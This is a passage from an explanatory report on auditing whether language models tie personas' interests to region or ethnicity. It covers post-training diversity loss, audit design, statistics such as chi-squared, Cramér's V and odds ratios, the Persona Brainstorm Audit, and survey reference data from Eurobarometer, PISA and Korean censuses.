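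Those percentages need a baseline, because random variation would sometimes make a single pattern the best match even if a model combined the two characteristics perfectly. The researchers calculated that this would happen in 40% of cases for GPT-4o-mini. If the model always ignored one characteristic, a single pattern would match best in 84% of cases, and the actual figure was 78%. With three characteristics, the sum of all three patterns was the best match in at most 10% of cases. The results for pairs were much the same when some of the models played one person at a time, and when two of them were explicitly told to combine the characteristics.

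If models also choose interests this way, a Brazilian accountant might get the interests of a stereotypical Brazilian or a stereotypical accountant, but rarely a mixture. It is hard to predict which, because in the survey test models kept the characteristic that mattered more among real people only 53–58% of the time, barely better than chance. Five models with full data kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than real people's answers warranted and religion 5 points less often, but kept gender 12.5 points more often. GPT-4o-mini was especially likely to drop minority identities, such as Black, Hispanic, Asian and Jewish.

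This complicates the idea that a model focuses on whatever identity a prompt mentions. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found nearly the opposite in free text, where race stayed prominent even in personas with full profiles. The kind of task may explain the disagreement, since a model can mention salsa or gospel music when it describes itself in an essay but not when it estimates survey percentages. Rennard and Xypolopoulos didn't include nationality or region among the seven characteristics they tested, so their results can't show whether models would keep or drop them.

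It is also uncertain whether models' answers depend on fewer attributes than people's do. By one measure in the European study, the predictable part of the models' answers depended on the equivalent of seven or eight equally important attributes, compared with six for people. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could rely on one or two attributes for each persona, but different ones for different personas.

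### Training that narrows the output

After a model has learned from raw text, developers train it further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. This post-training makes models more helpful, but it may also be one reason they give typical answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes research which found that people who rate answers tend to prefer conventional ones, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A model that learns these preferences perfectly will therefore favour conventional answers too.

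In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of variety in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released versions from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two finished models kept 38% and 34% of the original model's variety. In creative writing, 16 stories from the original model had as much variety as about seven completely different ones, while 16 from either finished model had as much as fewer than three. One finished model's stories were more varied in wording than the original's but more alike in content. Personas could likewise differ in wording while repeating the same few hobbies.

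Asking for variety doesn't fully reverse the loss of variety caused by post-training. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), post-trained models wrote less varied stories than the models they were trained from, even when they were asked to write several diverse stories at once.

How much variety a model loses depends on the training data. One version of Olmo 3 lost 62% of its variety after training on examples from two other models, and the next version regained part of it after training on a broader mix. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models have too much variety, so narrowing isn't inevitable. Post-training also can't explain everything. Llama 3.1 8B already tended to drop race before post-training, which changed that tendency by less than one percentage point.

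Narrow output creates a regional stereotype only when the hobby a model assigns most often differs between countries. If post-training led a model to give every persona the same hobby, countries wouldn't differ at all. That difference probably comes from the training text, and post-training could then turn a slight preference for one hobby into a near certainty. There is some evidence for each half of this explanation, but nobody has tested the two together on interests. A direct test would compare the hobbies a model assigns before and after post-training.

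### Requests for diverse people

The prompt may add to the effect. Someone who asks for "twenty diverse people" usually wants a realistic range of lives but doesn't specify how they should differ. In a profile of a few lines, a foreign name, a nationality and a matching pastime are an easy way to show variety. A model that writes all twenty in one reply can also avoid repeating hobbies. If it does, and includes one person per country, every country will get a different hobby, however similar their populations are.

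This is conjecture, but a researcher could easily check it by asking for personas from the same countries with and without the word "diverse", both one at a time and in groups, and seeing whether the hobbies become more closely tied to the countries.

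## How is the link between region and topic measured?

To measure the link, an auditor has a model write many personas, sorts their interests into topics and counts how often each topic occurs in each region. Earlier choices, such as which regions to compare and how to word the prompt, are harder than the counting because they can make an association appear or disappear.

### Choosing the regions

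"Region" can mean a country or a continent, and some audits use ethnicity as a substitute for either. This choice can change the result for the same personas. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of personas from two countries on one continent, and gives an interest in robotics to 30% of those from the first country and 2% of those from the second. If the share is 16% in both countries on another continent, the two continents have the same average, which hides the large difference within the first. A continent's average also depends on which of its countries supply most of the personas.

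An audit that records only ethnicity cannot distinguish between people of Chinese ethnicity in Malaysia, Canada and Peru. Country is usually the better unit for questions about place, partly because surveys of real people tend to report results by country. An auditor who records countries can also group them by continent later.

Models sometimes mix countries with larger regions when choosing where a persona lives. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, gpt-oss-20B's answers included "Central Europe", "Middle East" and "Central America" as well as countries. An auditor needs a rule for handling such answers before starting to count.

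### Choosing the prompt

An auditor can bring place into the prompt in several ways, or leave it out.

| Design | Invented example | Who chooses the place |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation | "Write a persona of an adult." | The model |
| Stated country | "Write a persona of an adult who lives in Kenya." | The auditor |
| Name alone | "Write a persona of an adult called Wanjiru Kamau." | The model, guided by the name |
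| Matched prompts | "Write a persona of a 34-year-old nurse who lives in Kenya", then the same for Norway, Peru and so on | The auditor |

Free generation shows what users get when they don't mention a place, but it can leave some rows of the table almost empty. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2024 the answers to a personality questionnaire and asked for a person who fitted them, without specifying race or location. In ten sets of 826 personas, GPT-4o made 99% of the people white and 0.05% Black. That is an average of less than one Black person per set, which is too few to estimate the group's interests.

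Stating the country in the prompt gives the auditor personas for every country, but it also makes country more prominent than it would be in many real requests. Giving only a name tests whether the model infers a background and then chooses interests to suit it. Names also suggest sex, age, religion and class, so the auditor needs many names per country. Otherwise the result may reflect the associations of one name rather than the country.

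Matched prompts change only the country and keep details such as job and age the same. When the prompt gives only the country, the model may choose different jobs or ages for different countries, and these can produce differences in interests. Comparing the two designs shows roughly how much of an association is due to those details. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) describes a similarly designed study of emotions, which crossed 110 nationalities with two genders and used several prompt templates. Several templates would also be useful for studying interests, because a result that depends on one wording is weak evidence.

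Whatever the design, the task should resemble the intended use. Lum and colleagues compared short artificial tests of gender bias with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, user personas and exercises for English learners. The artificial tests were no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased in the realistic tasks. Bias scores on the realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with one another. The models are old and the study covered gender and occupation rather than region, but the result is a reason not to judge a model's personas by its stories or its rankings of national interests.

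### Language, temperature and sample size

The language of the prompt can change the associations. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers recorded which other attributes the model added. They asked people in Britain which of the associations were harmful stereotypes. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. Some harmless associations were also specific to certain languages. For instance, stories in Hindi linked native citizenship with being South Asian, while stories in Italian linked it with being European. The study did not cover interests, but its results are a good reason for auditors to control the language of their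 prompts.

An auditor who asks for Kenyan personas in Swahili and Norwegian personas in Norwegian can't separate the effect of country from the effect of language. It is better to request personas from every country in the same language, then repeat the whole audit in another. Le Jeune and colleagues had native speakers translate their prompts by hand because automatic translation from English can shift the meaning.

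The temperature setting controls how often a model chooses less likely words. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a thousand requests may produce little more than copies of one persona. An audit should use the temperature that real users have, usually the default, and report it along with the exact model version and date.

The number of personas determines how precisely the audit can estimate each topic share. For a share q estimated from n independent personas,

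standard error = √(q(1 − q) / n),

and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. If 20% of a region's personas like robotics, the margin is 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 personas and 7.8 points with 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12% and 8%, an auditor needs about 880 personas per region.

Even large studies can have little data on each group. Le Jeune and colleagues collected about 650,000 stories, but that is an average of only 36 for each attribute value in a given model and language. With 36 stories, a share of 20% has a margin of error of 13 percentage points.

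The formula can also underestimate how much results vary between sets of personas. In the repeated sets from Amidei and colleagues, the share of women among GPT-3.5's personas had a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points across sets, about twice the 1.0 that the formula predicts. For GPT-4o, it was 1.4 points, close to the predicted 1.5. An auditor can check for this problem by running the whole audit several times and comparing the results.

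### Turning free text into topics

A persona's interest is described in a phrase, such as "builds small walking machines at weekends", and someone has to decide that this counts as robotics, a step researchers call coding. Borah and colleagues didn't need it, because their models ranked a fixed list of topics. Word statistics can't replace coding in an audit of written personas. Sethi, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Writes Personas*, calculated eleven measures of vocabulary richness for 450 personas written by GPT-4o and found that the persona's country predicted none of them. That could happen even if every persona from a country had the same hobby, as long as the descriptions used enough different words.

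The auditor needs written rules for coding interests by topic, and preferably settles them before seeing any counts by region. Drone racing, for example, could be coded as robotics, aviation or sport. If a persona has several interests, the auditor can either count only the first or make a separate yes-or-no table for each topic. The standard tests assume that each persona appears only once in a table, so they aren't valid if one persona is counted in several columns.

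Auditors now usually use a language model to sort most of the phrases by topic, because there are thousands of them. The model should be given only the phrase, without the persona's name or country. Otherwise, a model that has the same stereotype might put "building gadgets" under robotics for a Japanese persona and under crafts for a Peruvian one. Errors like this, which differ by region, can create an association between region and topic. Errors that are equally common in every region mostly weaken an association.

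People should therefore check a random sample of phrases from every region, without seeing the model's codes. Simple percentages of agreement are misleading when one topic is very common, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a person and the model agree on 90% of phrases and would agree on 60% by chance, then κ = 0.75. Calculating κ separately for each region shows whether the model codes some regions less accurately than others. Le Jeune and colleagues used three models as coders and checked their coding by hand in English and French. The models rarely invented attributes in those languages, but the researchers caution that this may not hold in the other eight languages.

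### One number for the whole table

After coding, the auditor has a table of counts, with a row for each region and a column for each topic. In the earlier example, a model wrote 1,000 personas each for regions A and B. If region and topic were independent, the expected count in each cell would be

E = row total × column total / n,

where n is the total number of personas. Robotics is the interest of 240 of the 2,000 personas, so each region should have 120. The chi-squared statistic, χ², adds up the squared gaps between observed counts (O) and expected counts, each divided by the expected count.

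| Cell | Observed | Expected | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, robotics | 200 | 120 | 53.3 |
| A, climate | 60 | 150 | 54.0 |
| A, everything else | 740 | 730 | 0.1 |
| B, robotics | 40 | 120 | 53.3 |
| B, climate | 240 | 150 | 54.0 |
| B, everything else | 720 | 730 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 214.9 |

For a table of this size, χ² exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time when there is no association, so 214.9 is overwhelming evidence of one. But χ² also grows with the number of personas. Ten times as many personas with the same topic shares would give 2,149. Cramér's V removes this dependence. For a table with r rows and c columns,

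V = √(χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1))).

Here the smaller of r − 1 and c − 1 is 1, so V = √(214.9 / 2,000), or about 0.33. In this table, V would be 0 if both regions had the same mix of topics and 1 if they had no topic in common.

Published formulas are worth checking because some contain errors. Kim's *Statistical notes for clinical researchers* divides by (r − 1)(c − 1) instead of the smaller of r − 1 and c − 1. The result is correct for a table with two rows and two columns, but it is 0.23 for the table here, and the error grows with the size of the table.

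V also depends on how broad the topics are. If the auditor had coded robotics and climate together as "science and technology", that topic would have 26% of the personas in A and 28% in B, and V would fall from 0.33 to 0.02 for the same personas. An audit with a few broad topics can therefore miss the kind of contrast that readers complain about, so it should report how V changes when the topics are narrower or broader.

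### Measuring single topics

V doesn't reveal which topics go with which regions, or in what direction. For that, the auditor has to look at single cells. One simple measure, often called lift, compares a region's topic share with the share in all regions pooled:

lift = q(topic | region) / q(topic).

Robotics has a share of 20% in A and 12% overall, so its lift in A is 20/12, or about 1.7. Lift is easy to explain, but it depends on which other regions are in the audit. If the auditor added 18 regions of the same size, each with a robotics share of 8%, the pooled share would fall to 8.4% and the lift in A would rise to 2.4. With two regions of equal size, lift cannot exceed 2. Le Jeune and colleagues kept only associations with a lift of at least 2, which would exclude robotics at its original lift of 1.7.

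The odds ratio compares two regions directly. The odds of an interest are the number of personas who have it divided by the number who don't. For robotics they are 200/800 in A and 40/960 in B, so

odds ratio = (200/800) / (40/960) = 6.0.

Adding other regions doesn't change the odds ratio. Readers often confuse it with the ratio of the two shares, which is 20/4 = 5. The two measures differ little for rare topics and a lot for common ones. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 4.2 to 8.5, so its size is still quite uncertain even with 1,000 personas per region.

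Rare topics cause trouble. Suppose three personas in A like falconry and none in B do. The odds in B are zero, so the odds ratio is infinite. The usual remedy is to add a small constant, often 0.5, to each of the four counts before taking the logarithm:

smoothed log-odds ratio = ln[ (a + 0.5)(d + 0.5) / ((b + 0.5)(c + 0.5)) ],

where a and b are the personas in A with and without the interest, and c and d are the same for B. *A Nonparametric Measure of Local Association for two-way Contingency Tables* (2012) explains that such a constant reduces both the bias and the instability of the estimate. For falconry, the smoothed odds ratio is about 7.0, which looks more dramatic than the result for robotics. Its 95% interval, however, runs from 0.4 to 136, so the data are compatible with almost anything. For robotics, smoothing only lowers the ratio from 6.0 to 5.9.

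### How much association chance produces

Even if a model ignored region completely, V would almost never be exactly zero. Random variation makes the topic shares differ a little from one region to the next. Every such difference raises χ², whichever direction it goes in, so the differences can't cancel out. When there is no association, χ² is on average about (r − 1)(c − 1), which means that

V ≈ √((larger of r and c − 1) / n).

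An audit of 1,000 personas across 20 countries and 15 topics has 300 cells, with an average of only 3.3 personas in each. Even for a model with no regional preferences, it would give a Cramér's V of about √(19/1,000), or 0.14. With 10,000 personas, V would drop to about 0.04. Two audits with different numbers of personas or countries can therefore give different values of V for models that behave identically.

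Bergsma, in *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s*, proposes a correction and shows in simulations that it helps most with large tables and small samples. It first subtracts the amount expected by chance, replacing any negative result with zero:

φ̃² = max(0, χ²/n − (r − 1)(c − 1)/(n − 1)).

It then shrinks the numbers of rows and columns slightly:

r̃ = r − (r − 1)²/(n − 1) and c̃ = c − (c − 1)²/(n − 1).

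The corrected measure is

Ṽ = √(φ̃² / min(r̃ − 1, c̃ − 1)).

In the two-region example, the correction lowers V only slightly, from 0.328 to 0.326. In an audit with 20 countries, 15 topics and 1,000 personas, it would lower a V of 0.20 to 0.15. An audit should specify whether the V it reports is corrected, because only some software applies the correction by default, such as one function documented on the R Project site.

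The correction estimates the strength of an association but doesn't test whether there is one. The ordinary chi-squared test is unreliable for sparse tables. Kim gives the rule that no more than 20% of cells should have an expected count below 5, and none below 1. The 20-country audit fails this rule because its expected counts average 3.3.

A permutation test avoids this problem. The auditor shuffles the region labels among the personas, which breaks any link between region and topic but preserves the totals, and then recalculates V. Repeating this 9,999 times shows how large V tends to be by chance. If 12 of the shuffled tables have a V at least as large as the real one, then

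p = (12 + 1) / (9,999 + 1) = 0.0013.

Readers can also compare the reported V directly with the average V of the shuffled tables. Le Jeune and colleagues used a closely related method, Fisher's exact test with random simulation, and reported the corrected V.

### Lists, duplicates and many tests

All of these tests assume independent observations, as a statistics tutorial on the medical site MDedge notes. Personas that a model writes in a single reply aren't independent, because the model can see the earlier ones as it writes the later ones. In a list of 20 Kenyans, it might settle into a theme or deliberately avoid repeating a hobby. If it settles into a theme, the list contains less information than its length suggests. The effective number of personas is

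n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of personas per reply and ρ measures how alike two personas from the same reply are. With 20 per reply and a modest ρ of 0.1, 1,000 personas are worth only about 345 independent ones.

The cleanest solution is to request one persona at a time. But some users want lists, and an audit of that use has to generate them. The permutation test should then shuffle country labels between whole replies if each reply covers one country, or only among the personas within each reply if replies mix countries.

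Removing duplicate personas changes the topic shares. Suppose that 100 of the 200 robotics enthusiasts in Region A are identical copies of one persona, Mara Lind. Keeping only one copy leaves 101 enthusiasts among 901 personas, so the share falls from 20% to 11%, close to the real share of 12%. But a user who asks for one persona still gets a robotics enthusiast one time in five. Duplicates are often a model's most typical output, so removing them hides some of the behaviour that the audit is meant to measure. An auditor who removes them should report the results with and without them.

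Testing many cells will produce false alarms. With 300 cells and a 5% threshold for each, about 15 would look significant even if region had no effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/300, or 0.00017. This keeps false alarms rare but misses many real associations. Other methods limit the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged cells. Le Jeune and colleagues first tested each table as a whole, then used one of these methods, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, to find the cells responsible. They chose it because it remains valid when tests depend on one another, as tests of cells in the same table do.

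### The Persona Brainstorm Audit

The largest audit to include personas' interests covers ethnicity, not country. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) call it the Persona Brainstorm Audit. Their prompt began "Brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" and asked for eight fields in a fixed order: name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education level, occupation and top personal interest. They collected 10,000 personas from each of 12 models at a temperature of 1. Nine came from OpenAI and three from the French company Mistral. The newest models, the GPT-5 family, date from August 2025.

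The models varied widely in how many distinct labels they used for interests and ethnicities. GPT-5 mini used 3,885 labels for interests, while Ministral 3B used 126. GPT-5 used 1,128 labels for ethnicity. The researchers had GPT-5 merge the models' labels, including its own, into 15 interests and 6 ethnicities, and people then checked the result.

Cao and colleagues calculated V for 16 pairs of attributes, each combining name, gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation with social class, education, occupation or interest. To compare tables of different sizes, they scaled V so that Kim's cut-offs for small, medium and large effects fall at 0.33, 0.66 and 1. They label anything above 1 "very high" bias. The results for ethnicity and interest were as follows.

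| Model | Distinct interests before merging | Duplicate personas | Scaled V, ethnicity and interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,501 | 3 | 1.232 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 662 | 246 | 1.155 |
| Mistral Medium | 211 | 2,060 | 1.055 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1,445 | 81 | 1.005 |
| GPT-4.1 | 700 | 19 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,885 | 37 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4 | 490 | 33 | 0.902 |
| GPT-3.5 | 374 | 63 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4o | 368 | 11 | 0.785 |
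| GPT-5 nano | 2,917 | 6 | 0.709 |
| Mistral Small | 307 | 443 | 0.702 |
| Ministral 3B | 126 | 776 | 0.642 |

Newer models did not reliably score lower. Among OpenAI's main models, the score fell from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and then rose through GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. Having more interest labels didn't guarantee a low score either. GPT-5 had four times as many labels as GPT-4o, but a much stronger association between region and topic.

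The scaled scores are easy to misread. For a table with six ethnicities, Kim's cut-offs are 0.04, 0.13 and 0.22, so GPT-5's score of 1.232 corresponds to an ordinary V of about 0.27, and GPT-4o's score of 0.785 corresponds to 0.16 or 0.17. The two-region example has a higher V (0.33) but would count as only a medium effect, because the cut-offs are higher for a table with two rows. These cut-offs are general conventions for judging effect sizes and are not specific to stereotypes.

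Chance can't explain the scores for ethnicity. With 10,000 personas, 6 ethnicities and 15 interests, a model that assigned interests regardless of ethnicity would have an ordinary V of about 0.04. Names had the strongest associations in the audit, with an average score of 1.143 for name and interest, but that table has 50 rows, one for each of the most common names. If only 2,000 of a model's personas had one of those names, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.16. Cao and colleagues' formula for V doesn't include the small-sample correction, so some of the gap between names and ethnicity may be noise.

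To check how stable the scores were, the researchers compared samples of 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 personas for six of the models. The scores for ethnicity and interest hardly changed, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.986.

They also told models to act as an expert in user research. The agreement was still 0.882, and they report no significant effect. But their test appears to have looked only for a reduction in bias, and its p-value for ethnicity and interest was 0.997. In a one-sided test, a p-value so close to 1 means the scores mostly rose, so the role-play prompt may well have strengthened the association.

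A third version of the prompt asked for diversity in gender, age, geographic region and other respects, and told the model to "avoid stereotypes and keep descriptions neutral and inclusive". It produced no significant reduction for any of the 16 pairs. Le Jeune and colleagues found that, in stories, forbidding stereotypes reduced the number of associations but encouraging diverse characters did not. The results might differ because the prompt that Cao and colleagues tested combined both kinds of instruction.

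In a test of whether the scores match human judgement, nine people compared charts of gender and occupation for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. All nine rated GPT-5 mini, which had the higher score, as more biased. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one pair of charts and didn't involve interests.

The design leaves some uncertainty about why ethnicity and interest are associated. Every request asked for 20 diverse people in one reply, which may encourage a model to give each ethnicity its own hobby. None of the robustness checks removed the word "diverse" or asked for one persona at a time. The model also wrote the interest last, after the occupation, and ethnicity was more strongly associated with occupation (1.091 on average) than with interest (0.902), so occupation may explain part of the link between ethnicity and interest. Comparing interests among personas with the same occupation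 would help to show how much it explains.

The audit has two larger limits as a measure of regional interests. It records ethnicity, not nationality, so a Nigerian in Lagos and a Black American in Atlanta could fall into the same one of its six groups. A model could treat their countries very differently without affecting the score, or it could associate interests with ethnic groups within the United States but none with other countries. The published breakdowns by category cover occupation and social class but not interests, so they don't show which interests the models gave to each group.

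The other limit is that the audit compares the personas with an equal mix of interests in every group, not with real people. The 1.232 for GPT-5 is strong evidence that its personas' interests vary with ethnicity, but the differences among real people could be smaller, equally large or larger.

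## What are a region's real interests, and are they due to the place?

To judge whether regional differences between personas are realistic, an auditor needs reference data on how many real people in each region have each interest. Market-research firms sell some of this data. Public sources mostly measure related things, such as whether people feel informed about technology or care about the environment, and which of these measures the auditor uses can change the result.

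### Surveys about technology

The closest public source on Europeans' interests is the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey. In 2021, 82% of EU citizens said they were interested in new scientific discoveries and technological developments, and 89% in environmental problems. These figures add up to far more than 100%, so they can't be shares of people's main interests. A model that made technology the main interest of 82% of its European personas would be badly wrong, even though it matched the survey figure.

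The next wave, in autumn 2024, covered 34,207 people in 35 countries. It opened with how well informed people felt, not how interested they were. The European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) gives these shares of people who felt "very well informed":

| Country | New science and technology | Environment, including climate change |
|---|---|---|
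| Denmark | 26% | 47% |
| Luxembourg | 25% | 49% |
| Sweden | 20% | 45% |
| Montenegro | 19% | 23% |
| Türkiye | 12% | 15% |
| EU average | 11% | 23% |
| Portugal | 2% | 3% |

People can be interested in something without feeling informed about it. In 2021, about 82% of EU citizens said they were interested in science and technology, but only about 66% felt at least moderately well informed about them.

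The two measures also rank countries differently. For the BBVA Foundation's *Study on scientific culture* (2024), people in 15 European countries, the United States, Israel and Turkey rated their interest in science from 0 to 10 and reported how often they talked about science and technology. Five countries show the contrast with the Eurobarometer:

| Country | Very well informed about science and technology | Interest in science (0–10) | Talk about science and technology quite or very often |
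|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 26% | 6.4 | 49% |
| Hungary | 4% | 6.3 | 43% |
| Bulgaria | 4% | 6.0 | 43% |
| Italy | 4% | 6.0 | 45% |
| Portugal | 2% | 5.4 | 42% |

Danes were more than six times as likely as Hungarians to feel very well informed, but both groups reported almost the same interest. If a model gave Danish and Hungarian personas an interest in science equally often, an auditor using the first column would conclude that it had erased a large difference, but would find nothing wrong using the second.

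None of these columns measures a hobby, but some Eurobarometer questions come closer. In 2024, 58% of EU citizens said they watched documentaries or read about science and technology, and 31% said they visited science and technology museums. But 37% gave lack of interest as a reason they sometimes found it hard to engage with the subject, which is hard to reconcile with the 82% who had called themselves interested three years earlier. The BBVA Foundation also asked about robotics, but only whether it would make life better or worse, which doesn't show whether people want to build robots themselves.

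### Concern about the climate

The largest recent source on the environment covers teenagers. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in the 2025 round, as Cormann (2026), in *International launch of PISA 2025*, announced in September. They also answered questions about their attitudes and activities. The OECD's *Students and the environment* gives the following averages for its member countries:

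| What students reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking after the global environment is important to them | 75% |
| They are interested in protecting the environment in a future job | 62% |
| In the past year, they discussed with friends or family how to have a positive impact on the environment | 56% |
| They could explain the increase of greenhouse gases well | 21% |

An auditor could therefore put the "climate share" of the same students anywhere from 21% to 75%. Even the 21% figure doesn't measure how many students have the climate as their main interest, since a student may be able to explain greenhouse gases because they came up in a test.

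The choice of question also changes how countries compare. More than 90% of students in both Korea and Indonesia said that looking after the environment was important to them. But 16% of Korean students cared about it and yet had neither taken part in any of five environmental activities during the year nor wanted a job that would help protect it. In Indonesia, fewer than 1% fell into that group, and the OECD average was 7%. Even the activities, which included giving up certain foods, choosing products for their sustainability and posting about environmental problems, weren't exactly pastimes. People can worry about the climate, as they do about crime or pensions, without making it a hobby.

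Surveys of news audiences measure exposure to a topic rather than interest in it. *Climate Change News Audience Report 2025* (Ejaz, Mukherjee and Fletcher, 2025) surveyed people in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. On average, 47% had come across climate news in the previous week, according to Creatives Unite's *Climate news engagement falling across Europe as trust gaps widen*. That figure depends partly on what editors published that week. It also includes people who scrolled past a flood report and leaves out people who are interested in the climate but avoid the news.

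### Searches, questions and chatbots

Records of what people do online avoid some problems of self-reporting. Borah and colleagues used questions on Yahoo! Answers, and an auditor could use search counts. But these records count questions or searches rather than people, so one hobbyist who looks up motor parts every day can add more to the total for robotics than fifty people who each search once. A school project or a popular film can also cause a burst of searches by people with no lasting interest.

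Data on chatbot use are even less suitable. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. That figure shows how widely students have adopted the technology, and it includes those who use it to study unrelated subjects, such as the French Revolution. An auditor would need to know what students ask about to learn anything about their interests.

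### Factory robots

Data on the number of industrial robots in each country are easy to find. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, divides the number of robots in use by the number of manufacturing employees. Its *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* puts Korea first in 2024, with 1,220 robots per 10,000 employees, or about one for every eight. Singapore had 818, Germany 449, Japan 446 and the United States 307.

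Korea's high ratio of robots to factory workers mostly reflects its industries rather than how much Koreans like robots. Electronics and car makers are the largest buyers of industrial robots there. Singapore's ratio is high partly because it has few factory workers. The ratio leaves out everyone who works outside factories, and people who work beside robots may not be interested in them. Germany has a higher ratio than Denmark (449 against 329), yet Danes rated their interest in science higher, at 6.4 against 6.0.

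China's figure shows how fragile the measure is. The previous year's edition, the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years*, ranked China third in the world, with 470 robots per 10,000 employees. The newer edition uses updated labour data and ranks China 22nd, with 166. Since 166 is a 17% rise on the year before, the revised figure for that year must be about 142, less than a third of the one first published. The drop came from the labour data, not from a loss of robots or a change in people's interests. Yet an auditor who used robot density as reference data would have sharply lowered the "correct" share of Chinese personas interested in robotics between editions.

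### Who answers, and how

Even if a survey question is well chosen, the respondents may not represent the right population. The climate news survey reflects each country's online population, which in Pakistan or India is likely to be younger, more urban and better educated than adults in general. Reference data for a prompt that asks for "an adult who lives in Pakistan" should cover all adults, but the online population may be a better reference if a company wants personas of its app's customers.

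PISA covers 15-year-olds who are in school, while most personas are adults. Its figures for "China" come from Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, which the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* lists among the top performers. These are prosperous eastern areas, and a farmer's child in Gansu may have different interests. More than half of the world's countries are missing from the 2025 round, even though it was the biggest so far. For those countries, an audit can show which interests a model gives to personas, but PISA can't be used to check whether they are accurate.

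People in different countries may also use answer scales differently. The OECD's *Student attitudes towards learning* warns that differences between countries may reflect "variations in response behaviour rather than true underlying differences". This could be happening in the Eurobarometer figures, where Denmark, Luxembourg and Sweden lead on both topics and Portugal is last on both. Danes may know more in general, or they may be more willing to say they are "very well informed".

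Comparing topics within each country removes much of this effect. In Denmark, 1.8 times as many people felt very well informed about the environment as about science and technology, while in Türkiye the ratio was 1.25. The Danish ratio doesn't depend on how readily Danes choose the top answer, provided they do so equally for both topics. But a ratio also hides real differences in how much people care about either topic.

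Translation adds more uncertainty. The Commission's interviewers worked in each respondent's mother tongue, so each question was asked in many languages. If the word for "interested" means "curious about" in one language and "involved in" in another, the shares will differ even if people's interests are the same. Wording matters within one language too. From 2022 to 2025, answers to two PISA questions about curiosity moved in opposite directions. The share of students who felt more curious than most people they knew rose in 59 of the PISA countries and economies, but the share who disagreed that learning new things is boring fell in 60.

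Finally, survey results can change over time because the interview method changed. The share of Swedes who felt very well informed about the environment rose from 25% in 2021 to 45% in 2024, while the share of Portuguese fell from 21% to 3%. The Commission had moved some interviews online during the pandemic, and both countries used a different method in 2024 than in 2021. All six EU countries with rises of more than ten points had changed method wholly or partly. Method can't be the only reason, since the share also rose by 15 points in Montenegro, where the Commission lists no change. Whatever the cause, an auditor could reach different verdicts on a 2026 model depending on whether they compare it with Sweden's 2021 or 2024 figures.

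### One set of personas, several verdicts

Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, measured how much the choice of reference data can matter for Nemotron-Personas-Korea, Nvidia's collection of a million Korean profiles. They checked sex, age and province, which are far easier to verify than interests because Korea publishes detailed official counts.

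Song and Hong sorted the profiles into 204 cells, one for each combination of two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces. They then calculated the total variation distance between the personas' shares q and the official shares p:

distance = ½ Σ |q(cell) − p(cell)|.

The result is the largest error possible for any group that one can build from the cells. In the earlier example, Region A's personas had 20% robotics, 6% climate and 74% everything else, while the people had 12%, 10% and 78%. The gaps are 8, 4 and 4 points, so the distance is 8 points. Here are some of the distances that Song and Hong found for the Korean personas:

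| Official statistics | Distance in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Resident register, April 2026 | 1.81 |
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.75 |
| 2024 census, including foreign residents | 1.42 |
| 2024 census, Korean nationals only | 0.56 |
| 2025 census, Korean nationals only | 1.39 |

A random sample of a million people from the official population would differ from it by about 0.51 points by chance alone. The personas differ from the April 2026 register by 3.5 times that much, but their distance from the 2024 census of nationals is within the range expected by chance.

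The register and the census differ because the register includes Koreans living abroad and the census of nationals does not. The population also changes over time. People aged 70 and over make up 15.17% of the personas, close to their 15.20% share of registered adults in January 2025. By April 2026 that share had risen to 16.30%. An auditor who compared the same personas with the later figure might mistake the country's aging for neglect of old people in Nvidia's method.

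Song and Hong recommend that anyone who reports such a distance give the source, its date and its definition of the population. They could not determine which statistics Nvidia had used, and the statistics closest to the personas are not necessarily the right reference. A pollster who studies Korean voters should compare the personas with the register, because Korean election polls use it for weighting.

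All these distances are under two percentage points. For interests, switching from one PISA question to another changed the share of students counted as climate-minded by more than 50 points. An audit of interests should therefore also quote the question behind its reference data, and preferably repeat the comparison with a second source.

### When education explains the gap

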